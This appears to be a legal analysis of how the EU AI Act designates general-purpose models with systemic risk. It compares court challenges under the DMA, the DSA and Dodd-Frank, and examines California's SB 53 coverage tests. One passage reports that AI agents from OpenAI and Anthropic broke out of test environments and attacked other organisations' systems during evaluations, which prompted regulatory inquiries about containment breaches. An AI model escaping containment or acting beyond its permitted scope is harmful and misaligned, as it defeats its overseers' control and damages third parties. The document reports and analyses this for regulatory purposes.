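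The Commission can ask a provider for documents and other information it needs to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine as large as one for failing to notify, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The Commission may ask for access to the model for that evaluation and can use outside experts.

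These powers are poorly suited to a model that the Commission has not yet designated. Article 92 allows evaluations to assess a provider's compliance or to investigate the risks of models that already have systemic-risk status. A provider below the threshold could object that neither purpose applies, because it has met its ordinary duties and its model lacks that status. A qualified alert would help, because Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers to assess the matter that the alert raises. Without an alert, the Commission could argue that checking compliance includes checking which duties apply, but a provider might still delay the tests by disputing this. If anyone can use or download the model, the AI Office can run many tests without asking the provider.

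### The right to be heard, and reassessment

The guidelines' sections on designation don't mention a hearing. The Commission promises one when it intends to reject a rebuttal, citing Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. Designation is clearly such a measure, so the same right should apply. The omission matters mainly because it leaves the details open, including how long the provider has to respond.

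Article 94 of the Act may guarantee providers a minimum time to respond before a designation. It gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, which ordinarily allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. It is uncertain whether those rules cover designation. Ten working days would be a short time to contest unfamiliar test results, and a provider given no more than that might have a reasonable complaint in court.

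After a designation under Article 52(4), the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". For example, if the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027 because it matches the best models at programming, the provider can request reassessment from 1 September. If three competitors have released much better models by then, the provider can cite those releases as a new reason. An argument that the Commission chose the wrong programming test in March would not qualify, and the provider should have made it at the hearing or in an action for annulment, which it had about ten weeks to bring.

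Even a good request for reassessment may achieve little, because the Commission must take it into account but only "may" decide to reassess, and it has no deadline. If the Commission reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A model that has fallen behind in capability could also stay designated for its impact if its customers have kept using it. The provider's duties continue throughout, and for a model with an 18-month commercial life, the first six-month wait takes up a third of that time.

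### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, which lists advice on classification among the panel's tasks and compute measurement among its areas of expertise. The panel first met shortly before 3 August, according to a Commission announcement of that day.

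The first information requests followed within a month of the Commission's enforcement powers taking effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting them on 26 August, so the earlier of the two reported dates, 24 August, is the plausible one. A Commission spokesman told her that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. They covered two subjects:

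- **Safety and security:** how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor use after release.
- **Transparency and copyright:** how companies comply with EU copyright law, and detailed summaries of the data they used for training.

Mondaq links the figure of more than 30 only to the copyright questions, and the number of companies that received the safety questions doesn't appear to be public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and confirmed that several Chinese firms had also received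 binding requests. The interview, published in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), does not identify the Chinese firms.

The Commission can request information from any provider of a general-purpose model. Neither the request nor the answer changes the model's legal status, but the answers could give the Commission the evidence for a designation, especially when they come from companies that had previously avoided contact.

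In the autumn, the Commission turned to models that had broken out of their test environments. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other organisations' systems during evaluations in the previous months. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on subjects such as evaluations and cyber risk.

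No designation under Article 52 or qualified alert appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission's report of the panel's November meeting mentions neither, nor does its *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of the member states' representatives' meeting on 18 November. Published alerts might not reveal much. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* quotes a draft rule under which the panel's secretariat would publish alerts without identifying information.

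On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law from the AI Act that regulates online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web. That decision covers the service and its audience, and doesn't determine whether any of the models behind ChatGPT has systemic risk under the AI Act.

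#### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list appears to be public. The Commission's web page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. This is weak evidence that no list has been published, since the Commission could have put it elsewhere, but a public list should be easy to find.

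The Commission's strongest defence for not having published a list is that the Act sets no deadline for the first one. Confidentiality is a weaker defence. Article 52(6) protects trade secrets, and a notice filed at the planning stage can reveal a product that the company hasn't announced. That would justify leaving out unreleased models, but hardly those already on sale. Nor can the Commission easily claim a lack of models, because the list must include notified models as well as designated ones, and the Commission has said that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models.

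Without a published list, a business that buys access to a model can't check with the Commission whether the provider has the extra duties. Competitors and researchers also can't point out omissions, which the Commission's designation powers are meant to correct.

### Models that are still in testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents of summer 2026 also started a dispute about whether the Act covers unreleased models. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market, in which case the Commission couldn't designate an unreleased model, however capable it is. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment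 and affects the EU market.

The Act's definitions support the lawyers' reading. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied in that sense. The official's reading also has an odd result, because duties to assess risk before release would start only after the harm they are meant to prevent.

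But the Commission has a stronger argument than the official's. Its guidelines treat everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model. If the escaped agent ran on a new version of a model that the company already sells, the Commission could say the model was already on the market. The duty to notify before training ends also suggests that legislators wanted some oversight before release. The hardest case for the Commission is a wholly new model that the company uses only internally, which the definition probably excludes.

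As of mid-October, the Commission had only asked questions. It had found no infringement and imposed no penalty, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted.

### The case for discretionary designation

The EU's legislators gave the Commission the power to designate models because they treated compute as an approximation of capability, which misses some models. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when it explains its test for general-purpose models. Designation lets it correct the result for a particular model without changing the threshold for everyone.

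Distillation is the clearest example. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If a company distils its own leading model, the Commission can probably treat the smaller version as the same model, and the duties already apply. But suppose a company uses 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model that took 2 × 10^26, and the two end up close in ability. The new model is below the threshold, and the company hasn't modified the competitor's model in the sense of the Commission's one-third rule. Designation is then the only formal way for the Commission to establish that the new model is covered.

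The power to designate models also gives companies less reason to stay just under the threshold of 10^25 training operations to avoid the Act's extra duties. If a company trains a model with 9.8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission can still designate it and apply those duties.

There are two objections to this argument. The first is that if efficient models become common, deciding on them one at a time will be slow, and the Commission would do better to set benchmarks that cover the whole group. It can do that by delegated act, but benchmarks take time to agree on and developers can train for them, so the general rule will still miss some models. The second and more serious objection is that the Commission has to find the model first. A company whose model is below the threshold files no notice, and the model may look unremarkable until someone tests it carefully. This objection doesn't apply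 to models that are already well known, for which designation would matter most.

### The case against

A provider can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify for designation. It can count the operations used in training, but Annex XIII lists seven criteria without weights, and the level of the most advanced models rises whenever someone releases a better one. The duties under Article 52(4) start only when the Commission informs the provider, so a company isn't penalized for having guessed wrong earlier. It may still have to change a product it has already launched, which makes planning harder.

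Delay is a more practical problem. The AI Office might receive a tip in January, send questions in February, get the answers by the end of March, test the model until May, send a draft decision in June and adopt the final one in July. The model would have been free of the extra duties for six months, and if it was the developer's best model in January, the developer may be about to replace it. A designation carries over to later versions built on the same pre-training run, but the Commission has to start again for a model built on a new one.

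Limited staffing makes delay more likely. Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2026, the Commission said in answer to a question that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 40 and 160 may not count the same jobs, but the gap is large. The Commission can reply that it can now draw on the panel's 60 experts and needs to designate only a few models, but the experts have other jobs, and AI Office staff still have to write each decision and defend it in court.

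Political pressure can affect designation because the Commission has a choice. A model over the threshold is in the category regardless of what the Commission wants, but Article 52(4) says only that the Commission "may" designate a model. Officials therefore have to single out a company, quite possibly an American or Chinese one, and can avoid conflict by doing nothing. The US government opposes international regulation of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report in which Virkkunen acknowledged that opposition and said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Uuk also notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, so the Commission faces pressure in both directions.

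A court can annul a designation based on politics rather than the criteria, but nobody has an easy way to challenge a failure to designate. The panel is the best safeguard against such a failure, since its members serve in a personal capacity and can issue an alert by a simple majority. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, as the European Commission announced in August, but he is one of 60. The Commission could still decline to follow an alert, but it would be rejecting the reasoned advice of experts it chose.

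## What courts have decided when companies challenged a designation

No court appears to have ruled on a designation under the AI Act, and the Commission has not published one that a provider could challenge. The nearest evidence comes from other laws that let an authority place special duties on a named company. Two EU laws are the most useful, because the Commission applies them, the same courts review its decisions, and both start from a numerical threshold. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, social networks or similar services are important routes for businesses to reach customers. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the other law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in August 2026. In the United States, the insurer MetLife challenged a designation that depended much more on the authority's judgement.

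| Challenge | Designation to first judgment | Result | Appeal, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok), DMA | 5 September 2023 to 17 July 2024: 10 months | Designation upheld | Pending; the court's adviser recommended dismissal on 15 October 2026 |
| Meta (Messenger and Marketplace), DMA | 5 September 2023 to 3 June 2026: 33 months | Messenger upheld, Marketplace annulled | None confirmed |
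| Apple (App Store and iOS), DMA | 5 September 2023 to 8 July 2026: 34 months | Designation upheld | None confirmed; the deadline was in September |
| Zalando, DSA | 25 April 2023 to 3 September 2025: 28 months | Designation upheld | Zalando announced one; no ruling is public |
| Amazon, DSA | 25 April 2023 to 19 November 2025: 31 months | Designation upheld | Amazon announced one; no ruling is public |
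| Technius (the adult site Stripchat), DSA | 20 December 2023 to 14 October 2026: 34 months | Commission's user count upheld | Deadline not yet passed |
| MetLife, US Dodd-Frank Act | 18 December 2014 to 30 March 2016: 15 months | Designation rescinded | Dismissed in January 2018 after a settlement |

### How strong a rebuttal must be: ByteDance

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests. First, the company must have a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and provide the same service in at least three member states. Second, the service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Third, the service must have reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

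ByteDance, which owns TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, and in court ByteDance no longer disputed that it had passed the three tests. It argued instead that the Commission had demanded too strong a rebuttal, and that "doubts" or "prima facie" evidence should have been enough to open a market investigation, the DMA's longer inquiry into contested cases.

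The General Court (2024) rejected this argument. Under the DMA, a company has to show that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper, with arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The court inferred from those two words that the arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. But it also held that the Commission can't require evidence that definitively rebuts the presumption, or ignore evidence that relates directly to the presumption merely because it isn't expressed in figures.

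ByteDance's evidence did not meet this standard. It said that its market value came mainly from its business in China and that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The court replied that the law requires only one of the two, so low turnover alone doesn't defeat the presumption. According to LexBlog, the court found that the Commission was wrong to treat the low turnover as irrelevant, but this didn't change the result. ByteDance also described TikTok as a challenger to larger networks, but the court found that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram and that its users were unusually engaged.

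ByteDance has argued on appeal that the General Court merged the test for rebutting the presumption with the test for opening an investigation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, a member of the Court of Justice who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, advised the court to dismiss the appeal. Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that judges follow such opinions in around four in five cases and expects a ruling in the coming months.

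Biondi kept the General Court's standard but described it differently. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also interpreted the DMA as requiring the Commission to open an investigation when a company meets that standard, although the law says only that it "may". But he would require companies to submit all their rebuttal evidence with the notification.

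Schrepel, who studies competition law, objects that the standard has no basis in that field, where the authority bears the burden of proof and companies may present new evidence in court. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. The standard therefore depends heavily on the wording of the DMA, so it is harder to apply under a law with different wording.

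### Rebuttals that the Commission accepted

Companies have succeeded more often with the Commission than in court. In September 2023, the Commission accepted without an investigation that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser met the numerical thresholds but weren't important gateways between businesses and customers. It opened market investigations into four other services whose owners had made strong enough arguments to warrant them: Apple's iMessage, and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service. In February 2024, it decided not to designate any of the four. The social network X also avoided designation after an investigation that ended in October 2024.

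Bing is the clearest example of an argument that succeeded. It had enough users to cross the thresholds, but Google handled the overwhelming majority of searches in the EU. The DMA's preamble, which the General Court quotes in its ByteDance judgment, allows the Commission to consider how important a service is relative to the overall scale of similar services. Bing, far behind Google, could therefore rebut the presumption, but TikTok, at about half the size of the leading social networks, could not. The Commission hasn't set a percentage as the cutoff.

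The owners of these services had no gatekeeper duties for them while the Commission investigated. The DMA's duties begin six months after designation, so a company with a plausible case against designation doesn't have to change a service that may never qualify.

Apple also challenged the Commission's decisions on iMessage, but the General Court held those actions inadmissible, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). EU courts ordinarily hear a company's challenge only if the decision changes its legal position. The Commission had not designated iMessage, so Apple had no duties to contest.

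### iPadOS, which missed the thresholds

The Commission can designate a company under the DMA even if its service doesn't meet every threshold. It did this for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU. The Commission opened a market investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS almost eight months later, on 29 April 2024.

The Commission gave three main reasons. Apple had about 110,000 business users, eleven times the threshold. The number of end users was close to the threshold, and the Commission expected it to rise. It also found that users were locked in because switching to another tablet is costly, and that app developers were locked in because they don't want to lose access to Apple's customers. Apple then had six months to comply.

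The iPadOS decision is the closest precedent for designating an AI model below 10^25 FLOP, but its value is limited because no court judgment on it appears to be public. The General Court's July 2026 judgment against Apple concerned the App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple had argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services, but the court treated them as one because they all connect app developers with users.

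### Counting users: Zalando, Stripchat and Amazon

The DSA has no equivalent of the DMA's rebuttal clause. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users can't avoid designation by showing that it poses little risk, so companies have disputed their user counts or the law itself.

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated that it had about 31 million platform users, based on the share of sales that came from outside sellers. The Commission counted everyone who had used the site, more than 83 million people. The General Court held that the Commission could treat all of them as having seen outside sellers' offers because Zalando couldn't distinguish those who had from those who hadn't, according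 to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*.

The Commission formally had to establish that the platform exceeded the threshold, but in practice the burden fell on Zalando because only its records could have supported a lower number. The court rejected Zalando's argument that the rules violated legal certainty. A company spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method led to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law", which is a reasonable objection.

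The Stripchat case tested the same problem more directly. Technius, which runs the site, reported about 31 million users. It had started with a larger number and then removed 49% of it to exclude people who left after viewing one page. The Commission replied that the larger number already excluded such visitors, and it used a figure of about 62 million. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the court allowed the Commission to reject a company's calculation even though no law prescribes a method, provided that it gives sufficient reasons. The Commission didn't have to produce its own corrected estimate of single-page visits when Technius hadn't done that analysis. (Legal 500 dates the designation to September 2023, but the Commission announced it that December.)

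Amazon did not dispute its user numbers. According to the General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), it had announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later. Amazon argued that the threshold itself was unlawful because online shops don't create the risks to society that legislators associated with very large platforms. Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025) reports that the court accepted the inclusion of marketplaces above the threshold. Legislators have wide discretion on such questions, and a large marketplace can spread illegal products to many people.

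### Duties while a case runs

DSA duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend them. Amazon asked the General Court to temporarily suspend its duties to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site and to offer recommendations that don't depend on profiling users. On 27 September 2023, the court's president suspended only the archive duty.

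The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension, which had relieved Amazon of that one duty for six months. He accepted that publishing the archive would probably cause Amazon serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. But he gave more weight to the public interest, because a suspension could have delayed the law's full effect for several years.

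ByteDance also asked for temporary relief, which the General Court refused on 9 February 2024, less than a month before the DMA's duties began to apply to TikTok.

Meta's case shows that winning in court may bring a company little benefit if the ruling comes late. According to Bellissens's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* (2026), Meta had accepted its designation for Facebook but challenged the decisions on Messenger and on Marketplace, Facebook's section for classified advertisements. Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* reports that the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation in June 2026 because the Commission hadn't adequately explained its reasoning. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls this the first successful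 challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

By then, the Commission had already removed Marketplace's designation. Meta had asked it to reconsider in March 2024, and in April 2025 the Commission agreed that Marketplace no longer had enough business users. Meta could still win in court because EU judges assess a decision on the facts and law at the time the Commission made it. The same principle worked against Technius, which recalculated its user figure as about 37 million in August 2024, eight months after the Commission's decision.

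### MetLife: a designation without a simple threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of federal financial regulators. The council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council used a numerical screen to choose candidates, but the final decision depended on its assessment of each company. In December 2014, it designated MetLife, then the largest life insurer in the United States. MetLife sued the following month.

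Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal District Court in Washington had to decide whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, a judge doesn't decide whether the company is dangerous. She asks whether the authority considered the relevant factors, followed its own rules or explained why it hadn't, and connected the evidence to its conclusion. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), she rescinded the designation on three grounds:

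- The council had published guidance in 2012 that treated a company's vulnerability to financial distress as part of the analysis. When it designated MetLife, it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, but didn't acknowledge that it had changed its approach.
- The same guidance defined a threat to financial stability as damage severe enough to hurt the broader economy. The council described how MetLife's losses might spread to other firms but didn't estimate how large the losses would be or show that they would destabilise markets.
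- The council had refused to consider what regulation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, *Michigan v. EPA*, under which an agency that has to decide whether regulation is "appropriate" normally has to consider its cost.

The Obama administration appealed. Under the Trump administration, the government and MetLife settled, and the appeals court dismissed the case in January 2018 without ruling on Collyer's reasons. Other American courts can therefore draw on her judgment but don't have to follow it. The third ground is the most contested. In 2019, the council adopted guidance that required it to weigh costs and benefits and to consider the likelihood of distress. It dropped both requirements in 2023.

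### Which lessons carry over to Article 52

The AI Act's rebuttal clause closely resembles the one in the DMA, adopted two years earlier, but the two clauses differ in ways that could change the result of a case.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments", with its notification | The same |
| How often rebuttals should succeed | "Exceptionally" | The same |
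| Strength of the arguments | They must "manifestly" call the presumption into question | The Act doesn't use "manifestly", but the Commission's guidelines do |
| What the company must show | It isn't a gatekeeper, because of the circumstances in which its service operates | Its model poses no systemic risk, because of the model's specific characteristics |
| If the arguments are strong | The Commission may open a market investigation | There is no investigation stage |
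| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days | None |
| Duties before the decision | None | All systemic-risk duties, on the Commission's reading |

#### The strength of the rebuttal

An AI provider could argue that the ByteDance standard doesn't apply to it. The General Court relied on two words, and Article 52 omits one of them, "manifestly". Legislators could have included it if they had wanted the same standard.

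The Commission has a better answer than the one in its guidelines. Under the DMA, a company that meets the high standard may get only an investigation, which can still end in designation. Under Article 52, a successful argument removes the model from the category immediately, and the provider has to "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. It would be odd to require less evidence for a more favourable result. A court will therefore probably require at least a high degree of plausibility, but it would have to derive that from the AI Act's own wording and purpose. If the Court of Justice rejects the standard in the ByteDance appeal, the Commission's position on AI models will be much weaker.

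Article 52 provides no investigation stage, which could hurt providers with good but complicated cases. The Commission investigated for five months before deciding that Bing and iMessage weren't important gateways, and Biondi's opinion would oblige it to open such an investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough. Under Article 52, a provider can only rely on the Commission's general duty to examine the evidence carefully and impartially.

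#### The evidence

The ruling that the Commission must consider non-numerical evidence should carry over easily to the AI Act. The court admitted such evidence even though the DMA's preamble restricts rebuttals to matters directly related to its numerical criteria. Article 52 of the AI Act refers more broadly to a model's specific characteristics, and the Commission already invites non-numerical evidence in its guidelines.

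The successful DMA rebuttals also suggest which providers have a chance of avoiding designation. For example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might score 30% on difficult programming tasks while the leading models score 85% or more, with similar gaps in other fields. Its position would resemble Bing's. A model that scores 70% and leads in one field would be more like TikTok, which was smaller than its main rivals but had grown quickly and kept its users' attention.

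If Biondi is right that all the evidence must come with the notification, the rule would be harsher for AI providers than for DMA companies. A DMA company has three years of user data when it notifies the Commission, while an AI provider may not yet have trained its model. A court could reasonably let the AI provider add test results that didn't exist when it notified, but neither Article 52 nor the case law guarantees this.

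#### The count

Zalando's defeat suggests that poor computing records could count against AI providers. Suppose a company's cluster performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations during a project, and the company claims that 4 × 10^24 of them went to unrelated experiments. If it didn't record the experiments separately, the Commission could argue that all the operations count towards the model, which would put it over the 10^25 threshold.

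But the Commission has less to start from under the AI Act. The DSA requires platforms to publish their user numbers, so Zalando, Amazon and Technius all gave the Commission a figure to accept or dispute. An AI provider that puts its training compute below the threshold gives no figure, so the Commission would have to obtain records or make its own estimate before it could hold poor bookkeeping against the provider.

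The Stripchat ruling also helps the Commission defend its non-binding method for counting compute. Even without a binding formula, the Commission can reject a provider's method if it explains why, though the provider can still show that its own method is better for a particular model. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court limited the use of informal methods when it annulled supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok. The Commission had fixed its method of counting users in the fee decisions themselves, although the DSA required a delegated act. It could face a similar problem if it treated its compute guidelines as binding law.

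Amazon's failed challenge makes a direct attack on the 10^25 FLOP threshold unlikely to succeed. The court upheld a threshold that allows no rebuttal, so one that lets a company argue for an exception should be easier to defend. A compute threshold becomes outdated faster than one based on user numbers, so a provider might still succeed by arguing that the Commission had neglected its duty to update the threshold. The provider would first have to show that the delay affected its own classification.

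#### Designation below the threshold

iPadOS is a useful but inexact precedent for models below 10^25 FLOP. In that case, the Commission had one user number far above its threshold and another just below it. For an AI model, it might have strong benchmark results and more than 10,000 business users, or only the benchmark results. Under the DMA, the Commission also "shall" designate a company that meets the gatekeeper requirements despite missing a threshold, whereas designation under Article 52(4) of the AI Act is optional.

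The Marketplace and MetLife cases suggest that designations under Annex XIII will be the easiest to overturn, because in both cases the authority lost because of its reasoning. A compute total needs little explanation once the parties agree on it, but in an Annex XIII decision the Commission has to explain why particular tests matter and why the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. If it designated one company's model for its programming ability but not another model with the same scores, it would need a convincing reason for the difference.

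MetLife's other arguments would be harder to use in the EU courts. Article 52 doesn't make the cost of compliance a criterion for designation, although a provider could invoke the general principle that EU measures must be proportionate. The Commission also doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster is before it designates a model, because the category depends on the model's capabilities or impact. The MetLife ground most useful in an EU court is the regulator's unexplained departure from its published guidance, because EU courts also expect regulators to follow their guidance or explain why they haven't.

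#### The time

If the Commission designated a model in March 2027 and the provider's challenge took as long as the ordinary cases in the table, the General Court would rule between July 2029 and January 2030. ByteDance's case was much faster because the court granted an expedited procedure, and at that speed the judgment would arrive in January 2028. But ByteDance had to shorten its application and drop some of its arguments, and an AI provider that wants a ruling while its model is still worth selling would probably have to do the same.

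## California: developers apply the statutory test to themselves

EU courts can review a designation because it is a Commission decision about a named company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted as the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), does not provide for such a decision. Developers instead apply the Act's four definitions to themselves.

### The four definitions

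Each definition depends on the one before it. A frontier model must be a foundation model, a frontier developer must have a frontier model, and a large frontier developer must be a frontier developer. A company that fails one test therefore doesn't need to consider the later ones.

| Term | Element | Number or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Trained on "a broad data set" | Judgement |
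| | Designed for generality of output | Judgement |
| | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Judgement |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | Number |
| | The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" | Mostly arithmetic, but "material" needs judgement |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or "initiated" its training | Mostly a question of fact |
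| | "Has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold | Number for past use, judgement for intended use |
| Large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Number |
| | Revenue includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control | Judgement where several owners share control |

The foundation-model test could exclude some very large models. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on protein structures, it can reasonably conclude that the data set isn't broad and that the Act doesn't apply. A model trained on code and mathematics is harder to classify, because code contains a lot of ordinary language and a good programming model can usually do other work. The test is unlikely to cause disputes about the best-known companies' general-purpose chatbots.

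The compute total applies to each model separately. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and makes two versions of it, one for programming and one for conversation, using another 2 × 10^25 for each. The whole project took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but each version took only 9 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier model. If one version had received both rounds of extra training, it would be over the threshold.

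Intention matters while a training run is under way. A company might plan to use 9 × 10^25 operations but reserve enough chips to continue to 1.2 × 10^26 if early results are good. Under the EU guidelines, it may have to notify the Commission because it can foresee crossing the EU's own threshold. In California, it can argue that it doesn't intend to cross the state's threshold until it decides to continue the run. The best evidence of its intention, such as budgets and internal messages, is in its own files.

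#### Building on another company's model

It is unsettled whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the computing used to train the original. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a cumulative count might make Airbnb a frontier developer. If the count started from zero, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products on openly available models with near-frontier abilities and have few duties under the Act.

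The definition of a frontier model supports the cumulative count, because it includes "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. The definition of a frontier developer supports counting only a company's own computing, because it depends on how much "the person" has used or intends to use. A company that adds 10^23 operations to someone else's model hasn't used 10^26 itself. The second reading seems better, but it isn't certain, because the Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

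The reference to one person may also create a loophole for corporate groups. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, but the Act has no equivalent rule for their computing. If one subsidiary trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company added 4 × 10^25, each could claim to be below the threshold. A court would probably treat that as evasion, but would have to rely on the Act's purpose to do so.

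### The revenue test's time lag

Suppose a company has revenue of $480 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. On 1 March 2027, it releases a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so the company is a frontier developer throughout 2027 but not a large one, even though its 2027 revenue is eight times the $500 million threshold.

When it releases the model, the company must publish a basic transparency report with information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a frontier AI framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk until 1 January 2028, when the model will have been on sale for ten months. The Act has no grace period, so the company should have its framework ready by that date.

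The lag can also keep a shrinking company under the heavier rules. A developer that earned $520 million in 2026 remains a large frontier developer throughout 2027, even if its revenue falls to $100 million. A takeover can end the lag early, because affiliates' revenue counts. If, on 1 July 2027, a company that earned $10 billion in 2026 buys a frontier developer that is not yet large, the developer probably becomes large that day.

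Using last year's revenue lets a company know its duties early in the year, once it has closed its accounts. A test based on current revenue would force it to forecast its sales or change category midway through the year. But a successful AI product can multiply a company's revenue within months, so the lag most benefits companies whose models are spreading fastest. Using revenue from the last four quarters would shorten the lag and still rely on completed accounts.

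### What the Act leaves out

The Act doesn't require developers to notify anyone that they are covered. It also doesn't create a register of developers, a procedure for official rulings on coverage, or a power to designate companies or models. Its only designation power lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for California's. A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to the office, and that declaration is the closest it comes to formally stating that it is covered.

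The definitions also don't mention any connection with California. A court would presumably require one before enforcing the Act against a foreign developer, but the Act doesn't specify whether an office, a group of customers or something less would be enough.

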